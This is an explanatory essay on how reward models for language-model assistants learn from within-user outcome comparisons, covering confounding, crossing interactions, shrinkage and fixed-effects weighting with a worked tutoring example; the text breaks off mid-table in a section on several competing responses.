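# When the best response differs by user: what reward models learn from pooled within-user outcome comparisons

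## What does comparing responses within one user remove, and what does it leave?

Reinforcement learning shapes much of a language-model assistant's final behaviour. The model writes responses, each response gets a score, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Traditionally, the scores are based on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. An outcome reward is based on what later happened to the user, such as whether they passed the test, kept the code, or came back satisfied. This is appealing because a response can read very well without helping the user.

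Several companies already train on signals like these, though mostly on ones that arrive quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding company Cursor turns users' reactions to its model into rewards, usually within an hour of the suggested edit. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot leave on about 0.1% of its messages. They list next-day return as another possible signal and warn that very long-term ones, such as retention, can be much harder to model. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) includes longer-term signals. Its model for the mental health chatbot Ash predicts 39 user behaviours after each reply, including whether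 the user returns within a set number of days.

Delayed outcomes that reflect a real benefit are harder to obtain. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of tutoring systems, they reflect learning more closely but are noisy and depend on simulated students. Most of the direct evidence on how reward models treat different users comes from preference labels and simulated feedback, and very little comes from delayed outcomes such as a quiz taken a week later.

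An outcome also exists only for the response a user received, while training needs scores for responses that nobody has received yet. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict how good a response is, then use its scores to train the assistant. If the reward model is wrong about which users benefit from which responses, the assistant will be wrong too.

A user type is a group of users who share a trait that may affect their outcomes, such as novices or experts. Experts may pass a test more often than novices whatever the assistant writes, which is called a baseline difference. If the types also tend to get different responses, the logs will show a correlation between response and outcome that the responses did not cause. This is called user-level confounding. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives two examples from language-model usage. A reader who likes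 concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate its summaries higher. A developer's familiarity with the code may affect both which assistant they use and whether the resulting patch works. Confounding can also arise with a single assistant, because an expert's question reads differently from a novice's and the model answers it differently.

### A tutoring example

Suppose a tutoring assistant can help a stuck student by writing out a full worked solution or by giving a hint. The outcome is whether the student passes a quiz a week later. In this invented example, half the students are novices and half are experts, and the assistant has been giving experts hints 80% of the time and novices hints 20% of the time.

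| | Pass rate after worked solution | Pass rate after hint | Hint minus worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Experts | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| Raw comparison in the logs | 64% | 80% | +16 points |
| Equal average of the two types | 70% | 65% | −5 points |

In the logs, the pass rate is 16 percentage points higher for hints than for worked solutions. But four in five of the students who got hints were experts, so the pass rate for hints is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%. Only one in five of the students who got worked solutions were experts, so the pass rate for worked solutions is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64%.

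Within each type of user, hints lower novices' outcomes by 20 points and raise experts' by 10. The average effect is minus 5, so removing the confounding reverses the sign of the estimate.

The corrected average still doesn't produce a good rule. Under the logged mix of responses, 72% of students pass. Following the raw comparison and giving everyone hints would lower that to 65%. Following the corrected average and giving everyone worked solutions would yield 70%, which is worse than the logged mix because the assistant was already giving most students the response that suited them. Giving every student the better response for their type would yield 75%, but neither average identifies that response for both types.

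### What cancels

Write the expected outcome for user u after response r as a sum:

Y(u, r) = a(u) + b(r) + g(u, r)

Here a(u) is the user's baseline, the part of the outcome that is the same whichever response they get. The term b(r) is the response's average effect across users. The last term, g(u, r), is the response-by-user interaction: whatever the response does for this user beyond what it does on average. (To make the split unique, let g average to zero across users for each response, and across responses for each user.)

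Now take two responses r and r′ for the same user and subtract:

Y(u, r) − Y(u, r′) = [b(r) − b(r′)] + [g(u, r) − g(u, r′)]

The within-user contrast removes the student's baseline, even if nobody measured it or knows whether the student was a novice. It also removes the effects of motivation, prior schooling and a quiet place to study, provided they add the same amount to the outcome after either response. The interaction between student and response remains, because it is part of the response's effect on that student.

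In the tutoring example, the baselines are 50 for novices and 85 for experts. The average effect of a hint over a worked solution is minus 5, and the interaction shifts that by minus 15 for novices and plus 15 for experts. Experts make up 80% of the hint column and 20% of the worked-solution column, so the 35-point difference in baselines contributes 0.6 × 35 = 21 points to the raw gap. Adding the average effect of minus 5 gives the full gap of 16. (The interaction raises both columns by 4.5 points, so it cancels, but only because the 80/20 split is symmetric.) Subtracting within users removes the 21 points that come from the difference in baselines. It leaves the effect of a hint for each type of user, which is minus 20 for novices and plus 10 for experts, a difference of 30 points. Because these effects have opposite signs, this is a crossing interaction, in which one response is best for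 some users and another is best for others.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw the same distinction in causal terms. A user trait is a confounder when it influences both which texts people score and how they score them. A trait that only changes how a given text affects people produces heterogeneous treatment effects, even under random assignment. Confounding therefore depends on how responses are assigned. If the tutoring company tossed a coin to choose each student's response, the raw comparison would be an unconfounded minus 5 points, but novices would still lose 20 points from a hint and experts would still gain 10.

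### Where the contrasts come from

A student can't get both the hint and the worked solution for the same problem in the same week and take the same quiz separately after each, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Developers can substitute for the missing outcome in three ways, each of which requires its own assumptions.

The most familiar is to show one person two responses to one context and ask which is better. The usual reward model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference of their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, writes it in a form equivalent to

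P(r beats r′) = σ(s(r) − s(r′))

where s is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so anything that depends only on the user or the prompt drops out, exactly as a(u) did above. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make this point about prompts and then argue that prompt effects are rarely so well behaved: the ideal length for a summary is not the ideal length for a story, and a term like that does not cancel.

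A preference label of this kind records what the person thought on reading the two responses, not how they later did on the quiz. Treating it as a comparison of outcomes assumes that people can tell in advance which response will serve them better, and a student who just wants the homework done may not be the best judge of that.

Researchers use simulated users to get two outcomes for one context, because a simulated user can be reset. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained a tutor against a frozen language model playing the student. They measured how often the student solved the test problem over 16 attempts before any tutoring, and again over 16 attempts after the dialogue, with the tutor's words hidden. The reward is the gain. This resembles the within-user contrast, with no tutoring as the second response, and it removes the baseline in the same way. However,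 they divided positive gains by the room left for improvement, which makes the reward depend on the baseline again. A rise from 40% to 60% counts as 0.33, while a rise from 80% to 90% counts as 0.5. That is a defensible choice about how much weight to give whose progress. The set-up also has only one student, so the baselines vary by problem and not by person.

Zhu and colleagues come closer to the contrast in the formula. They replay 1,500 openings of real conversations and let a simulated user continue each one under two different assistants, which keeps both the opening and the user fixed. A separate model predicts from each finished dialogue whether the user would return, and they average the differences between the two assistants. They checked that model against 16 live experiments, and where both simulation and live data showed a significant change, the two agreed on its direction 86%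 of the time. This is decent support for the average effect, b, but little evidence about g, since a simulator could get every average right even if all its users responded alike. *StudentSim* (2026) pools students deliberately, training its chess tutor with a simulator of students in general so that the reward would not depend on any individual's quirks. Contrasts from such a simulator can keep only the differences that appear in the text it reads.

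A second source of comparisons is a group of responses that the assistant samples for one prompt and a reward model scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works this way. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get that response's advantage, which determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. The standard version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

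Suppose the reward model had learned the true pass rates, and each group held two hints and two worked solutions. The novice's group averages 50, so after subtracting the average, hints get minus 10 and worked solutions plus 10. The expert's group averages 85, so hints get plus 5 and worked solutions minus 5. This removes the 35-point baseline gap between the users but preserves the crossing, with worked solutions still better for the novice and hints still better for the expert. Dividing by each group's standard deviation then turns these values into plus or minus 1, so the novice's larger difference between responses no longer counts for more, which is one way pooling can reweight users.

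All of this assumes that the reward model has learned the true pass rates. But the user receives at most one response from a group, so the other scores are predictions. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million single responses, pooled across users, each labeled by whether its reader left a heart. If a tutoring company did the same with its logs, and its reward model could not distinguish novices from experts by their questions, the model would score hints 16 points higher for everybody. Subtracting the group average would not remove those confounded 16 points, because a within-group comparison removes only what the reward model has credited to the context. Anything it has wrongly credited to the response stays in the training signal.

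Live tests give some evidence that the scores are reliable on average. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their model's mean scores for ten versions of the assistant and the change in hearts each version received from real users. The scores could still be wrong for particular kinds of users. Jin and Syrgkanis show that scores can be interpreted causally if they are learned from a randomized experiment, where a user's hidden state cannot affect what that user receives. Such experiments are expensive and annoy users, so they tend to be small.

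The contrasts can also be tiny when outcomes come late. When Zhu and colleagues picked among sampled replies by predicted return alone, the median advantage of the chosen reply was 0.010, against 0.140 for a score that combined many behaviours that come sooner. Whether someone comes back next week probably depends much more on the person than on one reply, so removing the person's effect may not leave much to learn from.

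The remaining option is to follow one user over time and give them different responses on different occasions. Only this option lets us observe both outcomes for the same user. Medicine has long done this in crossover trials, where each participant takes both treatments in random order, and in N-of-1 trials, which repeat the switch several times in a single patient. The same statistics apply here almost unchanged. *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2025) sets out the standard result that, in a linear model, subtracting two observations of one person removes that person's fixed effect. For a pass-or-fail outcome under a logistic model, the equivalent is to keep only the people who passed on exactly one of two occasions and model which occasion it was. The resulting model has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with the hint and the worked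 solution as competitors.

On the log-odds scale, the tutoring contrasts are −0.81 for novices and +0.81 for experts. They average exactly zero, whereas on the probability scale they average −5 percentage points. So novices and experts need different responses whichever units are used, but whether worked solutions are better on average depends on that choice.

Comparing responses within one user requires the user's baseline to stay stable. A student who improves over the term will do better after whichever response came second. Confounding can also return within a single student, as when a student asks for hints only on days when the material feels easy. Random assignment deals with this confounding, and random order evens out the effect of improvement across many students, though not for any one of them. The two occasions also have to match, which in tutoring means quizzes of similar difficulty.

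Comparing responses within one user also leaves carry-over, the effect of one response on outcomes after the next. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual remedy, a washout period without treatment, and notes that long-lasting or delayed effects make it hard to plan. A tutor's effects are meant to last. Suppose a worked solution in the first week adds 10 points to a novice's pass rate in the second week, whatever help they get then. Novices who get the solution first pass 60% of the time after it and 50% after the hint, so the contrast, hint minus solution, is minus 10 points. Those who get the hint first show the true contrast of minus 20. Randomizing the order gives an average of minus 15, which still has half the error of always giving the solution first.

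*Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (2020) shows that comparing each unit with itself over time recovers a weighted average of the units' own effects, provided that earlier treatments don't carry over into later outcomes. If they do, and assignments also depend on earlier ones, the comparison is wrong by an amount that grows with the lasting effect of the earlier response. An assistant that gives one student hints every week and another student solutions every week produces assignments of this kind. Statisticians can correct for carry-over when they know how long it lasts, as *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) does for experiments that switch treatments back and forth. But nobody knows how long the effect of a good explanation lasts, and waiting for it to wear off would mean waiting until the student forgot the explanation. Using unrelated topics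 for the two responses reduces carry-over but makes the two occasions less comparable.

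## How can one tell that the best response truly differs between users?

Suppose the tutoring company has collected clean within-user contrasts from thousands of students. The contrasts will differ from student to student, and this may be because the students need different responses. But the contrasts would also differ if hints hurt some students more than others and helped nobody, if students rated their lessons on different scales, or if some students were lucky on one of the quizzes.

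### Effects that differ only in size

In the tutoring example, giving a hint instead of a worked solution lowers novices' pass rate by 20 points and raises experts' by 10. If experts passed 75% of the time after a hint instead of 90%, the hint would lower their pass rate by 5 points. There would still be a response-by-user interaction, because the hint would lower novices' pass rate four times as much as experts', but worked solutions would be best for everyone. Knowing a student's type would no longer help the company choose, whereas in the original example it raised the overall pass rate from 70% to 75%.

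To establish a crossing interaction, the company has to show that hints help one group and hurt another. Showing only that the two groups' effects differ takes much less data, so a study can easily be big enough to detect an interaction but too small to show whether the best response changes. Suppose each student takes one quiz after a hint and one after a worked solution. With about 64 novices and 64 experts, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point difference between the two groups' effects at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting that hints help experts at all, it would need about 200 experts, because that effect is only a third as large.

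### Points, ratios and rating scales

Whether response and user type interact at all can depend on the units used to measure the effect. Suppose a worked solution, compared with no tutoring, raises the pass rate from 40% to 60% for novices and from 80% to 90% for experts. Novices gain more in percentage points (20 versus 10), but the odds of passing rise by a factor of 2.25 for both types, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as an odds ratio.

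| Measure of the gain | Novices | Experts | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in pass rates | +20 points | +10 points | Novices |
| Ratio of pass rates | 1.5 | 1.125 | Novices |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.67 | 0.50 | Experts |
| Difference in log-odds | +0.81 | +0.81 | Neither |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. A model of these students' pass rates needs an interaction of 10 points, but a model that works in log-odds, as the Bradley–Terry model does, needs none.

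Crossing doesn't depend on the choice among these units, because all four measures improve whenever the pass rate does. For outcomes like income, even the sign of an effect can depend on the units. Advice that makes a few businesses rich and costs most of them a little can raise average income while lowering the average of log income.

Ratings add a further problem, because people use the same scale differently. One student might give the worked solution a 9 and the hint a 3, while another gives them a 7 and a 6. The contrasts are 6 and 1, yet each response may have taught one student as much as the other. Choices between responses have the same problem. A careful reader who picks the better response 95% of the time has a log-odds of 2.9, and a hurried one who picks it 60% of the time has a log-odds of 0.4, although they agree about which response is better.

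Using more of the rating scale makes a user's contrasts larger but doesn't change their sign, so wide-scale raters don't create a crossing. They do make users look more varied than they are, and they count for more when a developer pools everyone's contrasts. Dividing each user's contrasts by that user's own spread fixes this but, like the same step in GRPO, also erases real differences in how much is at stake. Distinguishing wide-scale rating from higher stakes requires an outcome measured the same way for everyone, such as a shared quiz, because ratings alone can't separate them.

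### Why one contrast per user proves little

A single pair of pass-or-fail quizzes has three possible results: the student passes only after the hint, passes only after the worked solution, or gets the same result on both. If luck on the two quizzes is independent, an expert passes only after the hint 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2), and a novice does so 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). So if the company labeled everyone who passed only after the hint a "hint responder", 47% of that group would be novices, whose pass rate is 20 points lower after a hint than after a worked solution.

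The overall spread of the contrasts is no better a guide. In the example, the true effects have a standard deviation of 15 points, but single contrasts have a standard deviation of 62 points. If every student had a 70% chance after a worked solution and a 65% chance after a hint, single contrasts would have a standard deviation of 66 points. The contrasts would therefore vary slightly more in a class where students didn't differ than in the example, where students need opposite responses.

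The statistician Stephen Senn has long warned about this mistake in medicine. Genetic Literacy Project's *The problem with personalized medicine is that statistics are being misinterpreted* (2018) reprints one of Senn's examples, a trial in which the same 71 patients received two doses of a drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 only to the higher dose. The other 8 responded only to the lower dose, which makes little pharmacological sense. Senn attributes this to "response" varying from occasion to occasion rather than being a fixed property of the patient. Something about the patients did persist, since only about 13 would have responded to both doses if the two results had been unrelated. But that may just be because some patients had a milder condition, which is a baseline difference.

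Senn (2019) gives another example in slides from a talk. In a review of 23 studies of paracetamol for headache, 59% of patients on the drug had at most a mild headache two hours after treatment, against 49% on placebo, and the reviewers concluded that 10% of patients had benefited. The figures don't show this, because they would be the same if the drug raised every patient's chance of that outcome by 10 percentage points, or if it helped 30% of patients and hurt 20%.

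Repeating the comparison in the same person is what separates lasting differences from luck. If each user contributes k independent contrasts, and we average them for each user, then

observed variance = true variance + noise variance / k

*Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) shows that, in a series of N-of-1 trials, averaging over more contrasts reduces the noise but not the true variance, which is the variance of the users' real effects.

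In the tutoring example, the true variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. A pass-or-fail result with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the noise in one pair is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 for a novice and 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 for an expert. The average of the two is 0.365. Dividing the true variance by the observed variance gives the reliable share, which is the part of the spread between students that reflects real differences.

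| Pairs per student | Noise variance in the student's average | Reliable share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.365 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.018 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.004 | 86% |

Twenty pairs require forty quizzes, and a hundred pairs require two hundred, and the comparison assumes that the student's baseline stays the same throughout. A graded score is usually less noisy than a pass or fail, so it would require fewer pairs, but probably still more than most users of an assistant will ever supply. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation*, note that even large platforms have too few users to estimate effects accurately for very small groups.

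Learning that students differ is much easier than learning which student needs what. Two pairs per student are enough in principle. Luck on the first pair doesn't predict luck on the second, so any correlation across students between the two contrasts comes from lasting differences. In the example that correlation would be only 0.06, and the company would need roughly 2,300 students for an 80% chance of detecting it. The company would then know that its students differ in how they respond to hints, but it could still learn almost nothing about a particular student's needs from that student's own record.

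The simplest pooled analysis treats all the students' contrasts as independent. Araujo and colleagues show that if students do differ, this overstates the precision of the average effect. In the tutoring example, with 100 students and 20 pairs each, the standard error is about 2.0 points, but an analysis that treated the data as 2,000 unrelated pairs would estimate it at about 1.4.

### Shrinking towards the average

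The company still has to choose a response for each student, however short the record. Taking the student's own average contrast at face value would mean acting mostly on luck, and ignoring it would throw away the little that is known. The standard compromise is shrinkage:

estimate = m + w × (d − m)

Here d is the student's own average contrast, m is the average for students in general, and w is the reliable share from the table. Araujo and colleagues give an equivalent formula for patients, and *Posterior Average Effects* (Bonhomme and Weidner, 2021) gives one for judging teachers from a few classrooms each.

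Suppose one student has done 10 points better after hints, while students on average do 5 points worse. The formula estimates that hints help this student by about 1 point if the record has ten pairs, 3 points if it has twenty, and 8 points if it has a hundred.

This assumes the company knows nothing else about the student. If it knows that the student is an expert, it should replace the overall average with the average for experts, which is plus 10. Suppose that experts' true effects vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expert's own record should then get about 1% of the weight after one pair and about 17% after twenty, with the rest going to the average for experts. When records are this thin, any sensible estimator will treat users mostly as typical members of their type, even if nobody designed it to. A reward model fitted to each user separately would have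 the same shortage of data.

Shrunken estimates are good guesses about individuals, but Bonhomme and Weidner point out that they vary too little across individuals, while raw averages vary too much. With twenty pairs per student, the raw averages in the tutoring example would have a standard deviation of 20 points and the shrunken ones 11, compared with a true value of 15. Counting the students with positive estimates would therefore be a bad way to find out how many do better with hints.

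### Evidence from medicine

Crossover trials that repeat each treatment are the natural way to look for patient-specific effects, but they are rare. *Response heterogeneity*, an article on psychiatry and chronic pain, explains that such trials can be too long, too expensive or unethical, and that it is doubtful that the effects of a treatment like psychotherapy wash out fully. In Horizons' *The complicated hunt for personalised data* (2018), Senn said that researchers have barely tested whether patients' reactions to a therapy vary greatly.

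Ordinary trials, which give each patient only one treatment, offer a rough check. If a treatment helped some patients a lot and hurt others, outcomes would often be more spread out in the treated group than in the control group. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* reviewed such trials and found that in most, the spread hardly changed or even shrank. This is evidence against large individual differences, but it can't rule out a crossing. In the tutoring example, moving everyone from hints to worked solutions narrows the gap between the two types' pass rates from 50 points to 20, even though it helps one type and hurts the other. The check is useless for pass-or-fail outcomes, because their total variance depends only on the overall pass rate.

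Some effects clearly depend on patient type. For example, certain cancer drugs suit patients whose tumours carry a particular mutation. In such cases, researchers can test for the trait in advance, so they don't have to infer a patient's type from one good or bad result. But Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, cites an estimate that drugs chosen by genetics benefit less than 7% of US patients with advanced cancer.

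The review of outcome spread also points out that even if a treatment has the same effect on everyone, the best decision can differ, because people weigh benefits, side effects and costs differently. Lim (2025), in *To Each Their Own*, found something similar outside medicine, in a study of whether workers want information about their peers. About 15% preferred to avoid it because it was stressful, and it didn't make them more productive. Adapting the timing of the information to the type of worker raised welfare by up to 48% over treating everyone alike. An outcome reward based only on productivity would have missed the stress.

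### Evidence from education

The tutoring example resembles the expertise reversal effect, a well-known claim in education that detailed guidance helps beginners but hinders people who already know the material. Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, cite work including a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues for the view that worked examples become less useful as knowledge grows and can eventually do harm.

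Their own data support the first half of that claim better than the second. They analysed an experiment that randomly assigned 115 university students to study six statistics problems with or without worked examples, and then gave them a 26-point test. For students one standard deviation below average in prior knowledge, worked examples added 1.42 points, with a 90% interval from 0.27 to 2.57. For students one standard deviation above average, the examples subtracted 0.41 points, with an interval from −1.60 to 0.78. The examples may have hurt the more knowledgeable students, helped them a little, or had no effect, and Bichler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. Those students had also scored only about 7 of 26 points before the lesson, so probably few of them were experts.

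Other researchers use the word "reversal" loosely. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* (2026) gives one example that does cross, in which novices learned more from animations with added text and experts did better without it, and another in which the order of examples helped novices but made little difference to experts. *Exploring the pretraining effect in learning classical Chinese reading skills* (2026) describes two studies as expertise reversal although, by its own account, the more expert learners merely failed to benefit. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* (2026) even mentions research pointing the other way, in which worked examples were particularly effective for students who already knew more. The case for a real crossing in tutoring is fairly good, but a developer shouldn't assume it for a new subject or a new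 kind of hint.

Research on learning styles shows how crossings, where the best option differs between people, can seem more common than they are. The theory holds that people learn best when teaching matches their style, such as pictures for "visual" learners and speech for "auditory" learners. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matching instruction to style improved learning by about 0.3 standard deviations. On its face, this result supports personalization.

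However, matching can have an average benefit even when the same method is best for both groups. Suppose that audio beats visual material by A for auditory learners and by V for visual learners. Matching then gains A for the auditory learners and loses V for the visual learners, so its average benefit is (A − V)/2, or half the interaction. In one of the 21 studies, with 62 learners, A averaged about 2.2 standard deviations and V about 1.4. The average benefit from matching was therefore about 0.4 standard deviations, more than the meta-analysis found overall, even though both groups did better with audio on average.

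Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger therefore also counted how often matching helped at least two styles on the same measure of learning, and found 11 cases among 42 measures, or 26%. They counted any estimate above zero, however uncertain. If matching did nothing and the methods were equally good, two estimates would both be above zero about 25% of the time by chance. A few of the 11 are hard to attribute to chance, including those from a study of 66 learners in which both groups gained 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. But only 5 of the 21 studies met the quality standards, and most of the studies in which matching helped at least two styles did not. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger conclude that the benefits of matching are too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use.

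A still broader review by Hattie and O'Leary (2025) found almost no benefit from matching teaching to learning styles. It drew on 17 earlier meta-analyses and estimated the effect at 0.04 standard deviations, according to The ABP's *From Categories to Clarity*. The review also found a correlation of 0.24 between learning styles and achievement, which Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) attributes partly to studies that confuse styles with learning strategies. Even a genuine correlation would be only a baseline difference between students, which is no reason to teach them differently.

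Users' beliefs about their type can matter too. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger describe an experiment that gave students false results on a learning-styles test. The students scored higher when the material matched the style they had been told they had, but matching it to their actual test results made no difference. An assistant that tells users they are visual learners might therefore cause differences in outcomes that seem to confirm the label.

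### Evidence from AI advice

The best evidence on AI advice comes from a field experiment with real, delayed outcomes. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 640 Kenyan small-business owners either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or a standard business guide, and surveyed them over the next two months about revenue and profits.

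The average effect was close to zero. But for owners whose businesses had performed below the median beforehand, the assistant lowered performance by 0.09 standard deviations (p = 0.007), or about 8%. For those above the median, it raised performance by 0.19 standard deviations (p = 0.07), or about 15%. The difference between the groups was 0.27 standard deviations (p = 0.013). Otis and colleagues had preregistered this comparison. They had also planned to compare owners by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, and found no difference for either.

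So the harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says only that high performers "may have benefited". The results also depend on the units used, and were weakest after a transformation that compresses large values, which Otis and colleagues consider inappropriate for their measure.

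In a further analysis, Otis and colleagues used machine learning to divide the owners into two halves by how much they were predicted to gain from the assistant. The assistant lowered performance by 0.27 standard deviations in the half predicted to gain less and raised it by 0.35 in the other half, and both intervals excluded zero. High performers were 34 percentage points more common in the half that gained. This is good evidence that the assistant helped some owners and hurt others, but the study compared having an assistant with having a guide rather than comparing two responses.

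Differences between tasks can look like differences between users. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) found that AI assistance improved management consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as hard. If novices mostly brought tasks of the first kind and experts mostly brought tasks of the second, assistance would appear to help novices and harm experts, even if both groups responded identically to the same help on the same task.

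Task differences don't seem to explain the Kenyan results. Weak and strong performers asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their messages, and it was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group. The two groups differed in what they did with the advice. In an exploratory analysis of the owners' own descriptions, weaker performers with the assistant were 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising, which can easily lose money. Stronger performers more often described specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. A reward model given only the conversations would have had little basis for predicting which owners the advice would hurt.

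## What does one reward model learn when it cannot tell users apart?

Suppose novices and experts phrase their questions identically, so that nothing in the conversation reveals a student's type. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such a trait hidden context, meaning that it affects the feedback but the reward model never receives it as input. Hints still lower novices' pass rate by 20 points and raise experts' by 10, but the reward model can learn only one value for the effect of a hint. That value will be some kind of average, and the kind depends on how the developer fits the model and often on which responses users happened to get.

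### Averaging outcomes

The simplest way to pool within-user contrasts is a regression with user fixed effects. It gives every user a separate baseline and fits a single effect, β, for hints:

Y = a(u) + β × H + noise

H is 1 after a hint and 0 after a worked solution. To remove the baselines, subtract each user's own average from H and fit β to what remains. Take a user with n quizzes, of which a share p followed a hint. After the subtraction, H equals 1 − p on the np hint occasions and −p on the other n(1 − p). The regression multiplies these values by the outcomes, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared values. For one user,

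sum of products = n p(1 − p) × d

sum of squares = n p(1 − p)

where d is the user's own contrast, the average outcome after hints minus the average after worked solutions. With one user the ratio is simply d. With many users, the regression adds up both sums before dividing:

β = Σ n p(1 − p) d / Σ n p(1 − p)

So each user's contrast counts in proportion to n p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is largest for a user who got hints half the time and zero for a user who always got the same response. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (Juodis and Weidner, 2026) derives the same weights for users with unobserved traits and notes that two occasions per user are enough for the result.

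The tutoring company could therefore get very different answers from the same students:

| Hints given to experts | Hints given to novices | Quizzes per user | Weight on experts | Pooled effect of a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Equal | 50% | −5.0 points |
| 50% | 5% | Equal | 84% | +5.2 points |
| 5% | 50% | Equal | 16% | −15.2 points |
| 50% | 50% | Experts take four times as many | 80% | +4.0 points |

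No row has user-level confounding, and the effects on novices and experts are the same in every row. In the second row, an expert's weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a novice's is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the pooled effect is (0.25 × 10 − 0.0475 × 20) / 0.2975, or +5.2 points. The equal-weight average is still −5 points, so a company that gave everyone hints because of the pooled estimate would lower the overall pass rate.

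If the noise is the same for everyone, a user's contrast is more precise when n p(1 − p) is larger, so these weights give the most precise estimate when hints affect everyone equally. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2021) shows that even when effects differ, no other weighted average of them can be estimated more precisely, again assuming equal noise. But weighting by precision does not measure how many users a response helps. The more consistently an assistant already gives novices worked solutions, the less novices count in the pooled estimate, even though they are the users hints would hurt.

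The company could instead compute each user's contrast and average them equally, which economists call the mean-group estimator. This would give minus 5, but only if every user had tried both responses. If novices each took 20 quizzes with a 5% chance of a hint on each quiz, 36% of them would never get a hint. It is easier to prevent the problem by giving everyone hints at the same rate and weighting users equally, however many quizzes they take.

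### When the weights turn negative

All the weights so far are zero or positive, so the pooled effect must lie between minus 20 and plus 10. That guarantee can fail if a developer adds an effect for each week as well as for each user, which seems sensible because students improve over a term. Such regressions are common in economics. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) reports that 26 of the 100 most cited papers that the American Economic Review published from 2015 to 2019 estimate them.

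*Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) shows how this can go wrong with a small example, adapted here to tutoring. Two classes take quizzes for three weeks, and both start with worked solutions. Class B switches to hints in week 2 and class A in week 3. Hints raise scores by 1 point in the week a class starts using them and by 4 points in class B's second week, because the students have learned how to use them. Every effect is positive, but the regression estimate is −0.5 points.

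The estimate is the average of two comparisons. Between weeks 1 and 2, only class B switches, and it gains 1 point relative to class A, which is the correct effect. Between weeks 2 and 3, only class A switches, so the regression uses class B as the control group. But class B is already getting hints, and its benefit grows from 1 point to 4. Class A gains 1 point while class B gains 3, so the second comparison gives −2, and the average of the two is −0.5. Written as a weighted sum of the three effects, the estimate is ½ × 1 + 1 × 1 − ½ × 4, so the largest benefit lowers the estimated effect of hints.

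Their formula implies a simple rule when every user has one quiz a week. The effect on a user in a given week gets a negative weight if

user's share of hints + that week's share of hints > 1 + overall share of hints

For class B in week 3, the left side is 2/3 + 1 and the right side is 1 + 1/2. If the same share of users gets hints every week, the inequality can't hold, so a steady randomized experiment produces no negative weights. A gradual rollout, which is how companies often release a new style of response, can produce them. Negative weights distort the estimate only if effects differ between users or over time, but both are likely with a tutor. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille reanalysed one published dataset and found that 40% of the weights were negative. Their alternative estimator compares users whose response changes with users whose response stays the same over the same period.

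### Contamination between several responses

Real assistants choose among more than two responses. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that, in that case, the estimated effect of one response can include the effects of the others, even when there are no time effects and a company randomizes responses within each type of user.

Suppose the tutor can also answer with a guiding question. In this invented case, hints and worked solutions work equally well for everyone, while questions raise experts' pass rate by 20 points and lower novices' by 20. The tutor chooses at random, with different odds for each type:

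| | Worked solution | Hint | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Experts | 10% | 40% | 50% |

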